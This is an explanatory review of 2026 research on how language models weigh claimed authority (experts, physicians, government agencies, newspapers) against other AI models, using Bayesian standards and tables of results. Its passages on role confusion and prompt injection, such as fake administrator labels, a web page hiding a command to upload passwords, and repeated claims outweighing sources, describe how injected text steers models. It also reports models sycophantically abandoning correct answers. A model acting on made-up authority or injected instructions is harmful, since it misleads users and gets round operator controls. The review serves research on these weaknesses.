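# Do language models defer to claimed authority more than to other AI models?

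## What does it mean for a language model to trust a source?

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which can also search the web, run code and send messages. Much of the text these systems read comes with a claim about its source or reliability. For example, a user may repeat what a doctor told her, a search result may be labeled as verified, or another AI model may pass on its findings. That claim can change what the model does next, even when the rest of the text stays the same.

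Researchers use "trust" here to describe behaviour. A model defers to a source when it changes its answer or action towards the source's because of the identity the prompt gives that source. Claimed authority is wording that presents a claim or instruction as coming from someone with expertise, rank or verified status, whether or not it does. A peer model is another AI model whose answer, message or text the model under study reads. Whether models defer more to claimed authority than to peer models depends on the kind of peer output they read, whether deferring means accepting a claim or carrying out an order, and how the text reached them. Experiments often vary two of these factors at once.

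### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model reads as a single continuous stream of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. The stream contains the operator's instructions, the user's question, any retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning, one after another. Developers divide it with role tags, short markers that show where each message begins and what role it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for messages from whoever built the application, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the results of programs such as a web search.

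Role tags are a rough guide to where a message came from. The application sets them, and OpenAI allows developers to submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote. The user role can also hold any data a developer wants to supply. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for recording what an agent reads, likewise gives every message exactly one role, and it lists tool results under both the user role and the tool role. Neither scheme has a role for "another AI model". An engineer who connects two models therefore has to label one model's output as something else, usually a user message or a tool result, and that choice may affect how the second model responds.

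### Content, label and channel

A statement such as "the bridge opens at six" is content. A source label is the wording that credits it to someone, such as "according to the harbour master". The channel is how the statement reaches the model, which can be through the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a user message, or a tool result.

Labels are only text, so anyone who can write into a channel can write any label there. A user who types "message from the administrator" is still typing into the user's channel. Channels are harder to fake because the application assigns them. Developers train models to rank channels when instructions conflict, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Ye and colleagues argue that models often fail to distinguish labels from channels and treat text as coming from whatever role it sounds like, which they call role confusion.

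A good experiment changes one of the three and holds the others constant. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) varied the label. It gave models yes/no questions followed by a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO", and replaced the experts with friends or other language models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) varied the channel. It planted an error in a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, then presented the same claim as a user message, a tool result or a block of system memory, using a cryptographic hash to check that the text was identical. The label still varied slightly, because the tool was named "calculator", which suggests a competence at arithmetic that a user message does not.

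Other designs are harder to interpret. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judge models, which grade the output of people or other models. It puts a false authority cue in the system prompt, so if a verdict changes when the cue appears, the cause could be either the label or the system prompt's rank. The paper also varies who makes the assertion (a domain expert, a reviewer, an automated checker, an earlier AI judge or nobody in particular), which tests the effect of labels more directly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) set a note that begins "According to the verified source" against a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure". The two differ in how confident they sound as well as in who is speaking.

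A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the source. It may lean towards whatever it read last, or towards an option just because the prompt mentioned it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) acknowledges that its control, a filler sentence, does not rule out these explanations. A better control is a note that names the same answer without attributing it to anyone.

### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

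Suppose a tool result reads "the disk is full; delete the old backups". The first half is a claim, and whether to believe it depends on how reliable the tool is. The second half is an instruction, and reliability does not settle whether to follow it, because a source can be right about everything and still have no authority to give instructions.

Anthropic makes this distinction in its published guidance for Claude, its family of models. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, but it should treat any instructions in that output as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and then do what the user wants. OpenAI gives tool and assistant messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it to them.

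*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses coin tosses to distinguish trusting a source from following an instruction. In one condition, a source reports the probability of heads, and the prompt adds that the source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal reasoner would discount the report according to that record and drop it once enough tosses contradicted it. In another condition, the prompt instructs the model to treat the probability as exactly a given number regardless of any observations, so its answer should not change however the coin lands. A model might start with the same figure in both conditions, so new tosses are needed to show whether it believes the figure or is following an order.

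Wording alone does not always show whether a message is a claim or an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked the assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant only needs to report the question, but if the user has asked it to answer new emails, the question becomes a request to act on and may conflict with a standing rule against sharing project details. Below, "compliance" means carrying out an instruction, not accepting a claim.

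### What "peer-model output" can mean

The simplest kind of AI source is a statement that another AI gave some answer. Bajaj and Tiganj use lines such as "I also asked an LLM and it answered YES". They wrote these lines themselves, without needing a second model, so they measured how a model responds to a description of an AI.

A message from another AI agent may include reasons or a request, and its authority depends on the agent's role. Under Anthropic's guidance, when one copy of Claude directs others, they give its instructions the weight of an operator's or a user's, while it treats what they send back only as information. Claude should be courteous to an AI agent that negotiates for the other party in a deal, but it doesn't have to follow that agent's instructions.

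Some AI-written text isn't labeled as such. In two of the datasets in *Grounded but Not Immune*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the records of agents at work and was also one of the judges that graded them. The prompt didn't name an author, so authorship could affect the grades only through style or familiarity.

Experiments on reported answers, agents' messages and unlabelled AI text give different results, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

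### How researchers measure deference

Four measures recur in this research, and the first three concern belief. The fourth, attack success rate, concerns compliance with prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of questions first answered correctly on which the model switches to a wrong answer after a cue | A model gets 80 questions right, then abandons 20 of those answers after a note endorses a wrong one: 25% |
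| Harmful conformity | Probability that the model gives the answer of a source that is wrong | Experts are wrong on 100 questions and the model gives their answer on 30: 0.30 |
| Log-odds shift | Change in ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the model's probability for the answer the source endorses | p rises from 0.5 to 0.7: a shift of 0.85 |
| Attack success rate | Share of injection attempts after which the model does what the injected text asked | A web page hides a command to upload a file of passwords, and the agent uploads it in 5 of 100 runs: 5% |

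Flip rate and harmful conformity look alike, but only flip rate excludes questions that the model gets wrong without any cue. Kumar and Chopra exclude these questions to avoid mistaking ignorance for deference. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, models answered between 88% and 90% of one set of reading questions correctly with no source in the prompt. A model that ignored its sources would therefore still give the "source's" wrong answer 10% to 12% of the time through its usual mistakes. On a set of moral judgements, where unaided accuracy ran from 62% to 87%, this floor is 13% to 38%. Comparing harmful conformity across labels or with the floor is therefore informative, but comparing it with zero overstates the source's influence.

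Both measures also miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the answer. If a model's probability for the right answer drops from 99% to 60%, it may well give the same answer, which counts as neither a flip nor conformity. The log-odds shift does capture this change, which is about 4.2 towards the wrong answer. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Bajaj and Tiganj used the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned to the words YES and NO. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, let small models reason at length, up to 500 times per question, and used how often they gave each final answer. The two methods might not agree on the same model, so comparing figures from different papers needs some care.

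### How much trust is reasonable

None of these measures shows by itself that a model has done anything wrong. Judging that requires a standard, which probability theory provides for claims but not for instructions.

Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a probability p. A source then reports "yes", and this source is right with probability r, whichever answer is true. If the true answer is yes, the source reports yes with probability r. If the true answer is no, it does so with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule, the usual formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two:

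new odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of "yes" should rise by ln(r/(1 − r)), which doesn't depend on the starting probability p. A source of a given reliability should therefore shift a confident model's log-odds by the same amount as an unsure model's, although the resulting change in probability does depend on p.

| Source is right with probability r | Log-odds shift | A model at 20% for the source's answer should move to | At 50% | At 80% |
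|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 69% | 90% | 97% |

On a two-option question, a source that is right half the time should not shift the model's answer. A source that is right only 30% of the time should shift it by −0.85 in log-odds, which means away from the source's answer. The formula changes slightly with more options. Guo and colleagues use four-option questions and assume that a mistaken source is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. The shift is then ln(3r/(1 − r)), where r is how often the source is right, and it is zero when r is 25%.

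The bottom row of the table makes flip rates harder to interpret, because it shows that a model can be right to change its answer. A model that is 80% sure of "no" and is then told "yes" by a source that is right nine times in ten should end up 69% sure of "yes". It should flip even when the source happens to be mistaken. Deference is a fault only when the model moves more or less than the standard requires.

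The difficulty is usually in determining r, because a label such as "a domain expert" doesn't specify a number. In Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment, every source was right on about half the questions, whatever its label, so none of them deserved any weight. But a model that reads a single prompt has no access to that record, and it could reasonably assume that experts mostly get such questions right. Bare labels can therefore show that a model ranks its sources, but not that it overrates them. To show that, an experiment has to give the model some basis for estimating r, for example by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt, as Guo and colleagues do in part of their work.

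*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) acknowledges that Bayes' rule is not the only account of rational belief. In its tests, language models responded to supporting evidence as Bayesian norms require, but not to contrary or irrelevant evidence. This report uses Bayes' rule as a standard for comparison and does not assume that models compute it.

When sources make mistakes independently of each other, the shifts they justify add up. Three sources with r = 0.7 that all answer "yes" justify a shift of 2.54, enough to take an undecided model to 93% confidence in "yes". If two answer "yes" and one answers "no", the net shift is 0.85, the same as for one source. Nine such sources in agreement, the largest group Bajaj and Tiganj used, would justify a shift of 7.63, which would take an undecided model to odds of about 2,000 to 1.

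That last figure collapses if the nine did not judge for themselves. If eight of them copied the first, their agreement was certain from the moment the first one answered, and all nine together are worth 0.85. Partial copying falls in between. Let a second source copy the first with probability c and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy r. When the two agree, the second adds

ln [ (c + (1 − c)r) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − r)) ]

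to the shift. With r = 0.7 and no copying this is 0.85, and with certain copying it is zero. If the second source copies half the time, it adds only 0.27, less than a third of what an independent source would add. Bajaj and Tiganj point to the same pattern in research on people, where pooled judgements improve on individual ones when errors are independent, while social influence can produce herding.

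The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for peer models. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text, are likely to make the same mistakes even if neither has read the other's answer. When they agree, a model reading both answers should shift its belief by less than the sum of the shifts each would justify alone. A peer's agreement with the reading model's own answer is weaker evidence for the same reason. A model could therefore be right to give an AI's confirmation less weight than a human expert's, even if the two are equally accurate.

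## Do models follow human experts more than other AI models when both say the same thing?

In experiments that change only an answer's supposed source, models generally move further towards the answer when it is attributed to a human expert than when it is attributed to another AI. It is less clear whether they also favour an ordinary person over an AI, because the two experiments that compare them have conflicting results.

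### Nine experts against nine language models

Bajaj and Tiganj tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ questions are about a short passage that the model can read, StrategyQA questions take several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions call for moral judgements about short scenarios. The models could reply only YES or NO. Before replying, they read that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. The prompt never included reasons for that answer.

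A random draw decided whether the group was right on each question, so the group was wrong on about 150 of the 300 questions. Across the four models, that gives roughly 600 trials per dataset for each label and group size. Groups of nine had the following effect on those trials.

| Dataset | Harmful conformity, nine experts | Harmful conformity, nine LLMs | Difference | Error rate with no source |
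|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.365 | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.10–0.12 |
| StrategyQA | 0.390 | 0.155 | 0.235 | 0.04–0.11 |
| ETHICS | 0.639 | 0.387 | 0.252 | 0.13–0.38 |

The last column gives the four models' usual error rates, from the most accurate model to the least accurate. On BoolQ, nine mistaken LLMs raised the rate of wrong answers by 4 to 6 percentage points above the usual rate, while nine mistaken experts raised it by 24 to 26. The small rise for LLMs may not be deference, because an answer in the prompt might have the same effect whoever gave it, and the experiment didn't test an unattributed answer. On ETHICS, the usual error rates vary so much between models that nine LLMs could have added anything from almost nothing to 25 points.

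Nine friends had nearly the same effect as nine LLMs, with differences between −0.02 and 0.01 across the datasets. A regression on all the trials gave the same ranking. Calling the group experts instead of LLMs multiplied the odds that a model matched the group's answer by about 2.7, while calling them friends made no reliable difference. Group size mattered less than the expert label. Going from one respondent to nine multiplied the odds by about 1.4, if the regression used natural logarithms. Both multipliers are approximate because the regression also lets these effects depend on one another.

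### One human against one model

In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj made the sources disagree. The prompt said that one human had answered YES and one LLM had answered NO, or the reverse. Each question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the LLM right, so each source contradicted the answer the model had given on its own once. A model with no preference between the sources should therefore have switched to each one's answer equally often.

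| Dataset | Answers changed, expert against LLM | Of those, towards the expert | Answers changed, friend against LLM | Of those, towards the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.1% | 91% | 4.1% | 40% |
| StrategyQA | 7.1% | 95% | 4.0% | 38% |
| ETHICS | 12.7% | 81% | 9.5% | 28% |

Models usually kept their original answer. On BoolQ, they switched to the expert's answer in 6.5% of all trials and to the opposing LLM's in 0.6%. When models did switch, they strongly preferred the expert, and this preference appeared on all three datasets.

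Models don't simply prefer humans to machines. When they changed their answer in the friend trials, they followed the LLM between 60% and 72% of the time. Part of this could come from sentence order. The paper's example prompt puts the human before the LLM, and if every prompt did so, a tendency to follow the latest statement would have favored the LLM. That tendency can't explain the expert's advantage, because it would have worked against the expert too.

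Comparing "a domain expert" with "an LLM" changes both whether the source is human and whether it is an expert. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* has the same complication, because it compares a "human expert" with an "algorithmic agent" across eight models.

### How reliable does the model seem to think each source is?

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far nine mistaken sources shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds on BoolQ, compared with having no source in the prompt. Log-odds shifts capture changes in confidence that don't change the answer.

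Bayes' rule gives the shift that a source of known reliability r deserves, ln(r/(1 − r)). Run backwards, it gives the reliability that an observed shift s implies:

r = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

With nine sources, the implied accuracy depends on whether they judged independently. If they did, each contributes a ninth of the shift. For experts that is 7.97/9 = 0.886, which implies that each expert is right about 71% of the time. If the nine count as a single source, perhaps because they all relied on the same information, that source accounts for the whole 7.97, and the implied odds that it is right are about 2,900 to 1.

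| Label on the nine sources | Shift towards their wrong answer (95% interval) | Implied reliability of each, if independent | Implied reliability of the group, if one witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.97 (7.18–8.80) | 71% | 99.97% |
| Other LLMs | 3.70 (3.18–4.21) | 60% | 97.6% |
| Friends | 2.31 (1.89–2.72) | 56% | 91% |

The true figure for every row is 50%, since each group's answer was random. The table also shows that Llama gave nine LLMs noticeably more weight than nine friends. This difference was not visible in the answers, where the two groups produced wrong answers at almost the same rate across the four models.

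These reliability estimates assume that Llama's token probabilities are degrees of belief and that a source is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. They also attribute the whole shift to the source, although some of it may come from simply seeing an answer in the prompt. They use only trials on which the group was wrong, so they also assume a correct group would have had the same effect.

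Llama was right nearly nine times in ten without help, so the reliabilities in the independent column imply that it treats each expert as less reliable than itself, but the single-witness column implies that it treats the group as almost infallible.

The conflict experiment, which set one expert against one LLM, helps to show whether the nine sources counted as independent or as no more than one source. The net shift towards the expert should equal the expert label's effect minus the LLM label's effect. If the nine sources were independent, that difference is 0.886 − 0.411, or about 0.47. If they counted no more than one, it is 7.97 − 3.70, or 4.27. The measured shift towards a mistaken expert was 2.98, which is closer to 4.27 than to 0.47.

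That 2.98 probably overstates the effect of the expert label. When a friend disagreed with an LLM, Llama moved 0.09 towards the friend if the friend was wrong, but 2.48 away from the friend if the friend was right. If Llama assigned each source a fixed reliability, the shift would be the same in both cases. One explanation is that any disagreement in the prompt lowers Llama's confidence in its original answer, which was usually correct. On that explanation, the pull towards the LLM is about 1.2 and the loss of confidence is about 1.3. If the expert prompts caused the same loss, the expert's advantage over the LLM is about 1.7.

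Even 1.7 is more than three times the value we would expect if the sources were independent witnesses. Dividing 4.27 by 2.98 and by 1.7 gives a rough estimate that, for Llama, nine agreeing sources carry about as much weight as 1.5 to 2.5 independent ones. This estimate comes from one model on one dataset, but it suggests that Llama responds more to the label than to the number of people it describes.

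The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages. A log-odds shift of nearly 8 should overturn any answer that starts with a probability below 99.97%, yet nine mistaken experts led the four models to the wrong BoolQ answer only 36.5% of the time. If Llama was typical of the four, it began most questions at odds of thousands to one, which is too confident for a model that gets more than one question in ten wrong. Its log-odds scale is probably stretched, which would make the implied reliabilities too high for all three labels.

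### Twenty-one ways to report an opinion

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested a wider range of labels. They looked for wordings that encourage sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They gave 14 publicly downloadable models 42,608 trivia and science questions with a single short answer. Each question appeared alone and then with a right or wrong opinion, phrased in 21 different ways.

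Five of those wordings credited the answer to a third party: a friend, a friend who is an expert, an unrelated expert, an article, and ChatGPT. They were otherwise nearly identical, as in "ChatGPT said the answer is X" and "An expert in this area said the answer is X". With no opinion in the prompt, the models were right on about 57% of the questions. Wrong answers credited to the unrelated expert lowered that to about 41%, and wrong answers credited to ChatGPT lowered it less. When the suggested answer was right, crediting it to ChatGPT raised accuracy less than crediting it to any of the other four sources.

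This supports the ranking of experts above AI, with more models and without restricting answers to yes or no. The comparison with ordinary people is less clear. Bajaj and Tiganj found that friends had no more influence than LLMs, and less when the two directly disagreed, but in the trivia experiment a right answer from "my friend" helped more than one from ChatGPT. The two experiments used different models and questions, and the trivia experiment named ChatGPT instead of referring to "an LLM". A model may have learned something about ChatGPT's reputation that it doesn't apply to language models in general.

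The source of a right answer mattered most on the hardest questions and less as questions became easier, as one would expect if models rely on advice mainly when they don't know the answer. Seo and colleagues graded difficulty by how many of three other models could answer a question, so "hard" here means hard for language models.

The models responded to the user's opinion, but the user's claims of expertise or rank barely changed the effect. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 percentage points between "I am an expert in this area" and "I am not an expert in this area", whether the user's answer was right or wrong. The same was true of the experiment's test of rank, which compared "I will be evaluating your response" with "I always trust AI expertise". The user's stated confidence mattered more. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive of all 21 wordings. With it, accuracy on the hardest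 questions was 38% when the user was right and 13% when the user was wrong.

Seo and colleagues suggest that credentials mattered less in their study than in earlier ones partly because of the questions they asked. Some earlier studies asked about disputable matters, such as who counts as the father of physics. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because an unrelated expert had a large effect on the same questions. Models may discount expertise that people claim for themselves.

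The largest effect came from a prompt that involved no outside source: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this prompt cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Accuracy was 5% on the hardest questions and only 57% on the easiest.

A model that replies X here may be correctly reporting the view that the prompt attributes to the group, rather than showing extreme deference to it. Another version opened with the same "We think the answer is X" but then asked, "What do you think the answer is?" On the hardest questions, when the stated opinion was right, accuracy was 50% to 52% with that version and the plain "I think" version, against 70% with the version that asked what "we" think. The change in the final question therefore seems to account for most of the difference. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario.

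### Is it reasonable to trust experts more?

This deference to experts may not be a bias, because experts usually know more and the models had no way to discover that these experts were right only half the time.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, defend the principle behind this objection. They argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct. A model is sometimes given credible evidence for a wrong answer, or a baseless claim that happens to be true.

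The BoolQ results allow a rough check on whether deference to real experts would pay off. When nine experts were wrong, the models were still right 63.5% of the time. Suppose, generously, that they were always right when the experts were. If the experts are right with probability q, overall accuracy is then

q + 0.635(1 − q)

q has to be between 66% and 72% for this to match the models' unaided accuracy of 88% to 90%. On StrategyQA, where models do better alone, the same calculation gives between 71% and 91%. These are minimums, because the models would make some mistakes even with correct experts. Still, nine real experts who all agree about a short passage would probably exceed the BoolQ minimum by a wide margin, so deferring to genuine experts looks like a good policy on that dataset. But anyone can type "I asked 9 domain experts", and the models would defer just as much to a user who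 made the experts up.

More recent models also appear to use a source's credibility as information. Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models switched to that option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy on earlier questions was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source.

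Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's wrong belief influenced them about as much as before. A desire to please the user therefore doesn't explain the results well. They are consistent with the models estimating how reliable each source is, which must be true for the objection to hold.

But a model can follow credible sources more often than others and still follow them too often or too rarely. In another test, half of the suggested answers were right and would have corrected a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Both models could be reasonable only if Opus 5 was much more confident in its original answers than Sonnet 5 was.

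There is also some evidence that models respond to the word "expert" whether or not expertise is relevant. Answering a BoolQ question mostly takes careful reading of a passage that the model also has, so an expert's opinion should add less there than on a question that requires background knowledge. Bajaj and Tiganj found that when a group of nine gave a wrong answer, labeling its members as experts rather than LLMs multiplied the odds of following the group by 3.0 on BoolQ, 3.5 on StrategyQA and 2.8 on ETHICS. The effect is similar across the three tasks, even though they are very different. But "domain expert" could reasonably mean an expert in whatever the question requires, so this is suggestive at most. Bajaj and Tiganj leave open whether models treat the label as evidence or have learned to follow cues about whom to defer to.

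To tell whether the extra weight is excessive, a researcher has to know what the model assumes about its sources. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this for evidence in general. It asks a model how likely a claim is, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence, and compares that with the probability the model actually gives.

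The same method would work for source labels. Suppose a model puts the chance that the correct answer is "yes" at 20%. It also estimates that an expert would answer "yes" 90% of the time if that were correct and 10% of the time if it were not. After an expert answers "yes", the model's estimate should rise to 69%. If it rises to 95%, the model has given the expert more weight than its own estimates justify. Repeating the questions with "another LLM" in place of the expert would show whether the model rates AI peers as less reliable, or discounts their answers more than its reliability estimates justify.

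Atwell and colleagues point out that this is a test of consistency. A model that wrongly believes experts are always right would pass it by always following them. Researchers would still need to check the model's assumptions about experts and AI models against how often each is right on the kind of question being asked, and no single accuracy figure applies to every expert or every AI model.

Bajaj and Tiganj's design establishes that the label causes the difference, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how a model treats a real AI colleague, because the sources in the prompts gave one-word answers with no reasons, and the models had to reply in one word too. In practice, a peer model usually explains its answer, and the model reading it can check the explanation, ask a question or express doubt. The quality of the explanation might therefore offset the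 effect of the label, whether the source is described as an AI or an expert.

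## Which kinds of claimed authority move a model, and how far?

A prompt can claim authority by citing an expert of any rank, an institution, a document or a law. Models usually defer more to senior people than to junior ones, and more to institutions than to individuals. These preferences are uneven, though, and small changes in how a prompt presents a claim can cancel or reverse some of them.

### Students, professors and physicians

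Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". The person held one of four ranks in the relevant field, and endorsed the right answer in half of these prompts and a wrong one in the rest.

One of the 11 models was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers. It scored 54.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with no endorsement in the prompt.

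| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Points lost to the wrong endorsement | Change in entropy with the wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% | 1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% | 3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% | 9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% | 35.6 | −0.261 |

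Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it falls as the model becomes more confident. DeepSeek-R1's entropy rose when the mistaken person was a student or resident but fell when that person was a physician, even though more than 80% of the model's answers in the physician case were wrong.

Following real physicians would still be a good policy for the model, as with the nine experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. If a physician is right with probability q, the model's accuracy is 0.924q + 0.187(1 − q), which exceeds its unaided 54.3% once q passes 48%. Physicians who have passed their medical boards should easily be right more often than that.

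The size of the gaps in influence between ranks is harder to defend. A chief resident is a doctor near the end of specialist training and should do almost as well as a board-certified physician, yet the physician had far more influence. The next table shows the same jump in other models. It gives accuracy when the endorsed answer was right minus accuracy when it was wrong, in percentage points, so a model that ignored the endorser would score zero.

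| Model (MedQA accuracy alone) | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (54%) | −10.8 | −1.6 | 20.9 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B (62%) | −10.7 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (52%) | −11.9 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (31%) | −7.7 | −3.8 | −0.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (26%) | 8.9 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 91.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think (28%) | 54.0 | 65.0 | 79.8 | 86.4 |

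Mammen and colleagues describe a gradual response to rank, but in five of these six models the last step up in rank has a larger effect than the previous two combined, which looks more like a threshold at the top title. Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate when a chief resident was wrong as when one was right, but its accuracy was 94% when a physician was right and 27% when a physician was wrong.

Four models had negative numbers, meaning they did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. They were moving away from the student's answer. With four options, that makes sense only if the student is right less than 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps texts often present a beginner's opinion in order to correct it, and the models learned to expect the correction.

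Comparing right and wrong endorsements is more reliable than comparing either with the unaided score. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 52% to 70% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Trust in a beginner's wrong answer can't explain an 18-point gain, so the added line probably changed something else, such as how readily the model produced an answer letter. Comparisons with the unaided baseline are also unreliable for confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's entropy fell by about 0.4 when any of the three junior people endorsed a wrong answer and by 0.59 when the physician did, so most of the fall had nothing to do with rank.

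In law, the effect followed seniority less closely. Gemma-3-12B scored 46% on law exam questions by itself. Its accuracy fell by 14.7 points when a wrong answer came from an undergraduate, 25.4 when it came from a third-year law student, 21.5 from a law clerk and 39.7 from a senior legal counsel. The senior title again caused the largest drop, but the law student caused a larger drop than the clerk.

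In mathematics, Gemma-2-9B's score fell 2.0 points when the suggested answer was attributed to a high schooler, rose 0.8 for an undergraduate, and fell 9.1 for a graduate student and 15.7 for a professor. Models changed their answers most often in this field, which Mammen and colleagues find surprising because it is the most objective of the three. One explanation is that the models had little reason to prefer their own answers. All 11 scored between 18% and 36% alone on these five-option questions, where guessing would score about 20%. The researchers read off the probabilities of the answer letters and didn't let the models write out any working, so the models had to do any algebra in one step.

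For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence on whether reasoning protects a model from false authority. A follow-up by two of the same researchers addresses this more directly. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a graded response to medical ranks in three small models, and step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed the harm. The task also matters. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), false authority statements did more harm when reasoning models judged factual answers than when they judged which response people would prefer.

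### Governments, newspapers and strangers

A source can also carry authority without personal credentials. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The two tables matched except for one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named a different source. The researchers also invented the sources, so the models could not rely on a particular newspaper's reputation.

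They measured how much adding source labels to a pair of tables changed the probability of each table's answer. They also showed every pair in both orders, because many models lean towards the first or second table regardless of content.

Models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, above named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same after three changes to the prompt's wording, and 11 models kept it when they could also reply "Can't be answered". Most models rarely gave that reply, although nothing in the tables resolved the conflict.

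The gap between two named sources can be much smaller than the gap between a named source and none. In Gemma-3-4B, a government label gained 29.6 percentage points against a table marked "No source available" but only 3.4 points against a table from a social media user. The words "No source available" may account for part of the larger figure, because they can read as a warning. When the researchers removed them, almost all the models still favoured tables from institutions over unlabelled ones, but less strongly, and naming an individual no longer helped consistently.

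It is also unclear how much of the ranking reflects government authority, since the models may have responded to relevance too. Schuster and colleagues matched each agency to its subject, so a civil registry was the source for a person's date of birth. A sensible reader would trust a registry on that subject more than an account called @AthleticStub3286.

Another result is consistent with models weighing whether an authority's expertise is relevant. Adding "Prof." or "Dr." to a person's name had only a slight effect in this experiment, whereas the professor in the mathematics questions led models to answer many more of them incorrectly. A professor has no special knowledge of a stranger's birthday. However, the two designs differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that models weigh relevance.

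Popularity had a more consistent effect. All 13 models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

Repetition can overturn the whole ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government source's claim against one from social media, which they presented in three ways.

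| How the social media claim appeared | Users making the claim | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 33.9 |
| In two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 30.0 |
| In one table that named two users | 2 | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media claim in both two-table versions but stayed with the government in the one-table version. Yet the one-table version has as many sources as the first two-table version, and the second two-table version adds no evidence, because it only repeats a claim from the same source.

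Models therefore seem to respond more to how many times a claim appears than to how many people make it. This fits Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that the word "experts" mattered more than the number of experts in a single sentence. Agents that pass around a claim from one web page could produce the same effect, because the prompt would contain many copies of a claim from a single source.

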